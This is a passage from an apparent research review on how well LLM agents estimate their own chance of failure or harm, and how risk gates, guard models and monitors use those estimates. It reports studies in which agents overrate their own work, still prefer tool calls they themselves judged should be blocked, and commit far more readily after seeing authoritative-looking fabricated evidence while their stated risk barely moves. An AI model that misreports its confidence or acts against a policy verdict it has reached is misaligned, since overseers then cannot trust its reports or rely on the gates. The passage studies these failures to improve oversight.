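Each unnoticed mistake roughly doubled the odds that a later request would fail. An agent making a series of database changes may therefore face a much higher risk at the tenth change than at the first, without having seen any reason to raise its estimate.

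*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found one exception to the general overconfidence, Claude Opus 5. In a preliminary study, agents rebuilt programs from scratch and scored their own work from 0 to 100 before hidden tests graded it. Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, with several scores in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50%.

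The models predicted the mark their work would receive, not the probability that it would fail. Opus 5 also had little room for overconfidence, because its accuracy was 96.8% and its predictions could exceed that by only about 3 points on average. It still made large errors in the usual direction, overestimation. When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt the PHP language, both predicted about 70% for work that earned 7% and 14.5%.

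### Tools that raise or lower confidence

Tools can change an agent's confidence without making it more accurate about its own mistakes. The pilot study by Xuan and colleagues compared three versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first had no tools, the second was prompted to use one, and the third was trained with reinforcement learning to use one. The table shows average confidence on questions that all three got wrong.

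| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024, code interpreter | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500, code interpreter | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of feedback. A web search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while code that fails gives a definite error. This is plausible, but they used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the difference in subject could explain part of the contrast. The improvement is also only relative, since a model that is 87% confident in its wrong answers would still get most of them past a gate.

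### Events in the outside world

Language models can do much better when they have data on similar cases. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of experts simulated by language models estimated how often AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks. For each estimate, the panel had the other agents' descriptions and results, but not the result it was predicting. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.6 to 4.1 points. Predicting the other agents' average result gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points, so the panels used more than the base rate.

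DeepSeek's forecasts of cancer trials, described earlier, did worse than the base rate. Part of the contrast with the panels is that a success rate over many tasks has a middling value that a forecaster can get nearly right, whereas a single trial is either completed or not. The panels also started from closely comparable results. An agent could similarly be shown the harm rates of past migrations and asked to predict the rate for a new but similar kind. The panel results make this worth trying, but they don't show that the agent could tell which individual migration will go wrong.

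### Harm from the agent's own actions

A risk gate needs the probability that the agent's next action will cause harm. Among AI papers published since September 2025, no study seems to have asked an agent for this probability, let the action run, and compared the answer with the harm that followed. The closest studies differ from this design in who makes the prediction, what they predict, or what the prediction is compared with.

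*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested seven models that predict the consequences of an agent's action before the agent takes it. Some had fairly good overall accuracy but missed many of the risky cases, and they often failed to identify which safety rules an action would break. When harmful actions are rare, a model can have high accuracy and still miss most of them. For example, if 10 of 100 actions are harmful and a model flags only two of them, with no false alarms, it classifies 92% of the actions correctly but misses 80% of the harmful ones (own calculation).

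In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a language model acts as a guard, rating the risk of another agent's actions from 0 to 100. The test set has 125 actions that people labelled as safe, needing approval or blocked, with extra weight on ambiguous ones. Because these labels reflect what people thought should happen to each action, a guard could match all of them and still be badly wrong about how often such actions do damage.

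Hossain and colleagues' monitor produces a calibrated risk estimate, but it bases that estimate on nine features of a plan, such as its length and whether it includes irreversible steps, not on anything the agent reports.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated the probability of failure and the severity of 120,000 actions in each of 20 runs, then compared gates with equal computing budgets. Ranking actions by probability alone left serious harm in 14.75% of task attempts. Ranking them by probability times severity cut this to 5.82% but sent almost twice as many actions to a person. Calibration mattered less, since giving the paper's own method uncalibrated scores raised its rate of serious harm by only 1.2 points, from 7.02%. The effect of calibration depends on how much error the simulation added to the scores, and nobody knows whether real agents estimate harm that accurately.

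The results on task failure can't fill this gap, because an agent can complete its task and still cause harm. Models also failed between 27% and 78% of the time in the studies above that compared stated probabilities with benchmark results, which leaves plenty of room to understate the risk. If the real risk of harm is 1%, an agent can understate it by at most one percentage point, while an agent that cautiously says 5% overstates it fivefold. Models that are overconfident about hard tasks could therefore exaggerate rare harms.

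### Whether stated risk changes what the agent does

If no gate controls an agent's tool calls, a good risk estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models do this, using the abstention scheme described earlier. The prompt included the penalty for a wrong answer. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% confident when it is 100.

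As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' confidence and rate of abstention didn't change much. The clearest case was GPT-5-nano. Its average confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, was 51%, far too low to justify answering at penalties of 10 or more. Yet its decisions matched those implied by its confidence only 19% of the time. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

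Wang and colleagues then had code apply the threshold to each model's stated confidence. This raised every model's score on those questions, but all ten still scored below the zero they would have earned by never answering. The models' stated confidence was too high, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.47 and 0.85, and they had not acted on it when deciding whether to answer.

Barkan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about decisions, describing models as approximately rational decision makers with overoptimistic estimates. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for a correct solution and costing $1 for a wrong one. The model could solve half the tasks. It stated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined. Barkan and colleagues based their conclusion on the finding that most decisions to accept or decline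 depended on whether the stated chance was above a consistent threshold.

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes fixed and looked for the confidence threshold that best fitted a model's decisions. A model that always accepts when its confidence is above 60%, whatever the penalty, would pass their test and fail the one by Wang and colleagues. So would a model that accepts everything, since a threshold of zero fits it perfectly (own derivation). Models may consistently act on their confidence without taking into account the penalty for a mistake.

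With experience, an agent's actions can become more cautious than its reports. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about the ideal 50%, but its stated chance of success had fallen much less. After the same kind of failures, GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate or its stated chance of success.

Agents can also become less cautious while their stated risk barely changes. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave agents fabricated evidence about events that nobody could predict. Their stated probability moved by 3 points, while their decision to commit moved by 48. Tests with scrambled evidence suggest that the evidence's authoritative presentation caused this more than its content did. Someone auditing only the probabilities would have missed nearly all of the change. Similarly, an agent might report a 10% risk both before and after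 opening an official-looking dashboard, but ask for approval only before opening it.

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. In their simulated workspace, some tool calls were possible but broke a stated policy. The models sometimes judged correctly that a call should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal state during the judgment could still identify the forbidden calls from the model's state while it was choosing an action. The best AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.88.

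Chen and colleagues then altered those internal states directly. A change that reliably pushed the verdict towards "block" had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on the choice of action as a change designed to affect the action itself. The written verdict may matter more than the state behind it. In Mistral, one of the models, swapping in the state from a matching scenario strongly affected the later action when the verdict flipped, but hardly affected it when the verdict stayed the same. These findings concern policy verdicts and preferences among possible calls. Nobody has repeated the work with probabilities of harm and actions that the agent actually carries out.

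A gate in code applies the risk threshold even if the agent wouldn't. But stopping the right actions doesn't necessarily prevent failures, a point made in the titles of two 2026 papers, *Calibration Is Not Control* and *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts would fail, and a monitor correctly flags 18 of them but also flags 8 of the 80 that would succeed. If interrupting the agent rescues 3 of the 18 but ruins 4 of the 8, the monitor reduces the number of successes from 80 to 79 (own calculation). Whether to interrupt also depends on the resources needed for further checking, which is the subject of *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026).

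False alarms were fairly harmless in Cuadron and Gupta's coding experiments. When they rejected correct work at random, the code still worked after about 98% of the needless repairs. Telling agents truthfully that a request had failed, and allowing one repair, raised the share of 20-request projects they completed from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also broke working features in more projects, and rejecting every second correct submission cancelled most of the benefit. Interrupting a database migration could do much more harm than interrupting a code change, because stopping halfway may leave the database in a state that nobody planned for.

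### Why the results differ

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on language models' calibration mixed. Most of the evidence on agents predicting their own success shows that they overestimate their chances on difficult work, and that their estimates separate success from failure only slightly better than chance. Findings differ on how large the error is, whether it is smaller in newer models, and when models underestimate their chances instead.

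In the experiment by Suvarna and colleagues, task difficulty affected overconfidence less than the choice of model did. Moving to the harder set of tasks lowered the forecasts almost as much as it lowered actual success, so overconfidence grew by only 2 to 3 points, while changing the model made a difference of up to 26 points. Difficulty matters most near the ends of the scale. Opus 5, for example, nearly always succeeds, so it has little room to overestimate its chances.

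Wording moderately affects models' estimates. The request to find bugs moved average estimates by 12 to 15 points, about as much as GLM-5.2's entire error. But when Barkan and colleagues warned models that a failed attempt would be a very costly mistake, all of them were still overconfident on 1,140 short programming tasks.

The evidence that newer models are better calibrated is weaker. On those short tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Opus 4.8 overrated its work and Opus 5 underrated it, but this difference may not reflect progress, because Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also changed the question. Opus 4.8 had to print a score at the end of its task, based on its "own sense of effort", while Opus 5 answered a separate question afterwards about how well it had done.

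The same model can be too harsh in one study and too generous in another. Opus 5 scored its own programs too harshly, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own too generously. When Cuadron and Gupta had them review code by unnamed authors, Opus 5 was among the models that accepted most of the wrong code, and GPT-5.6 was among those that rejected about half of the correct code. A model's overconfidence can therefore vary with the task, and a correction measured on code reviews could make the same model's risk reports on database migrations less accurate.
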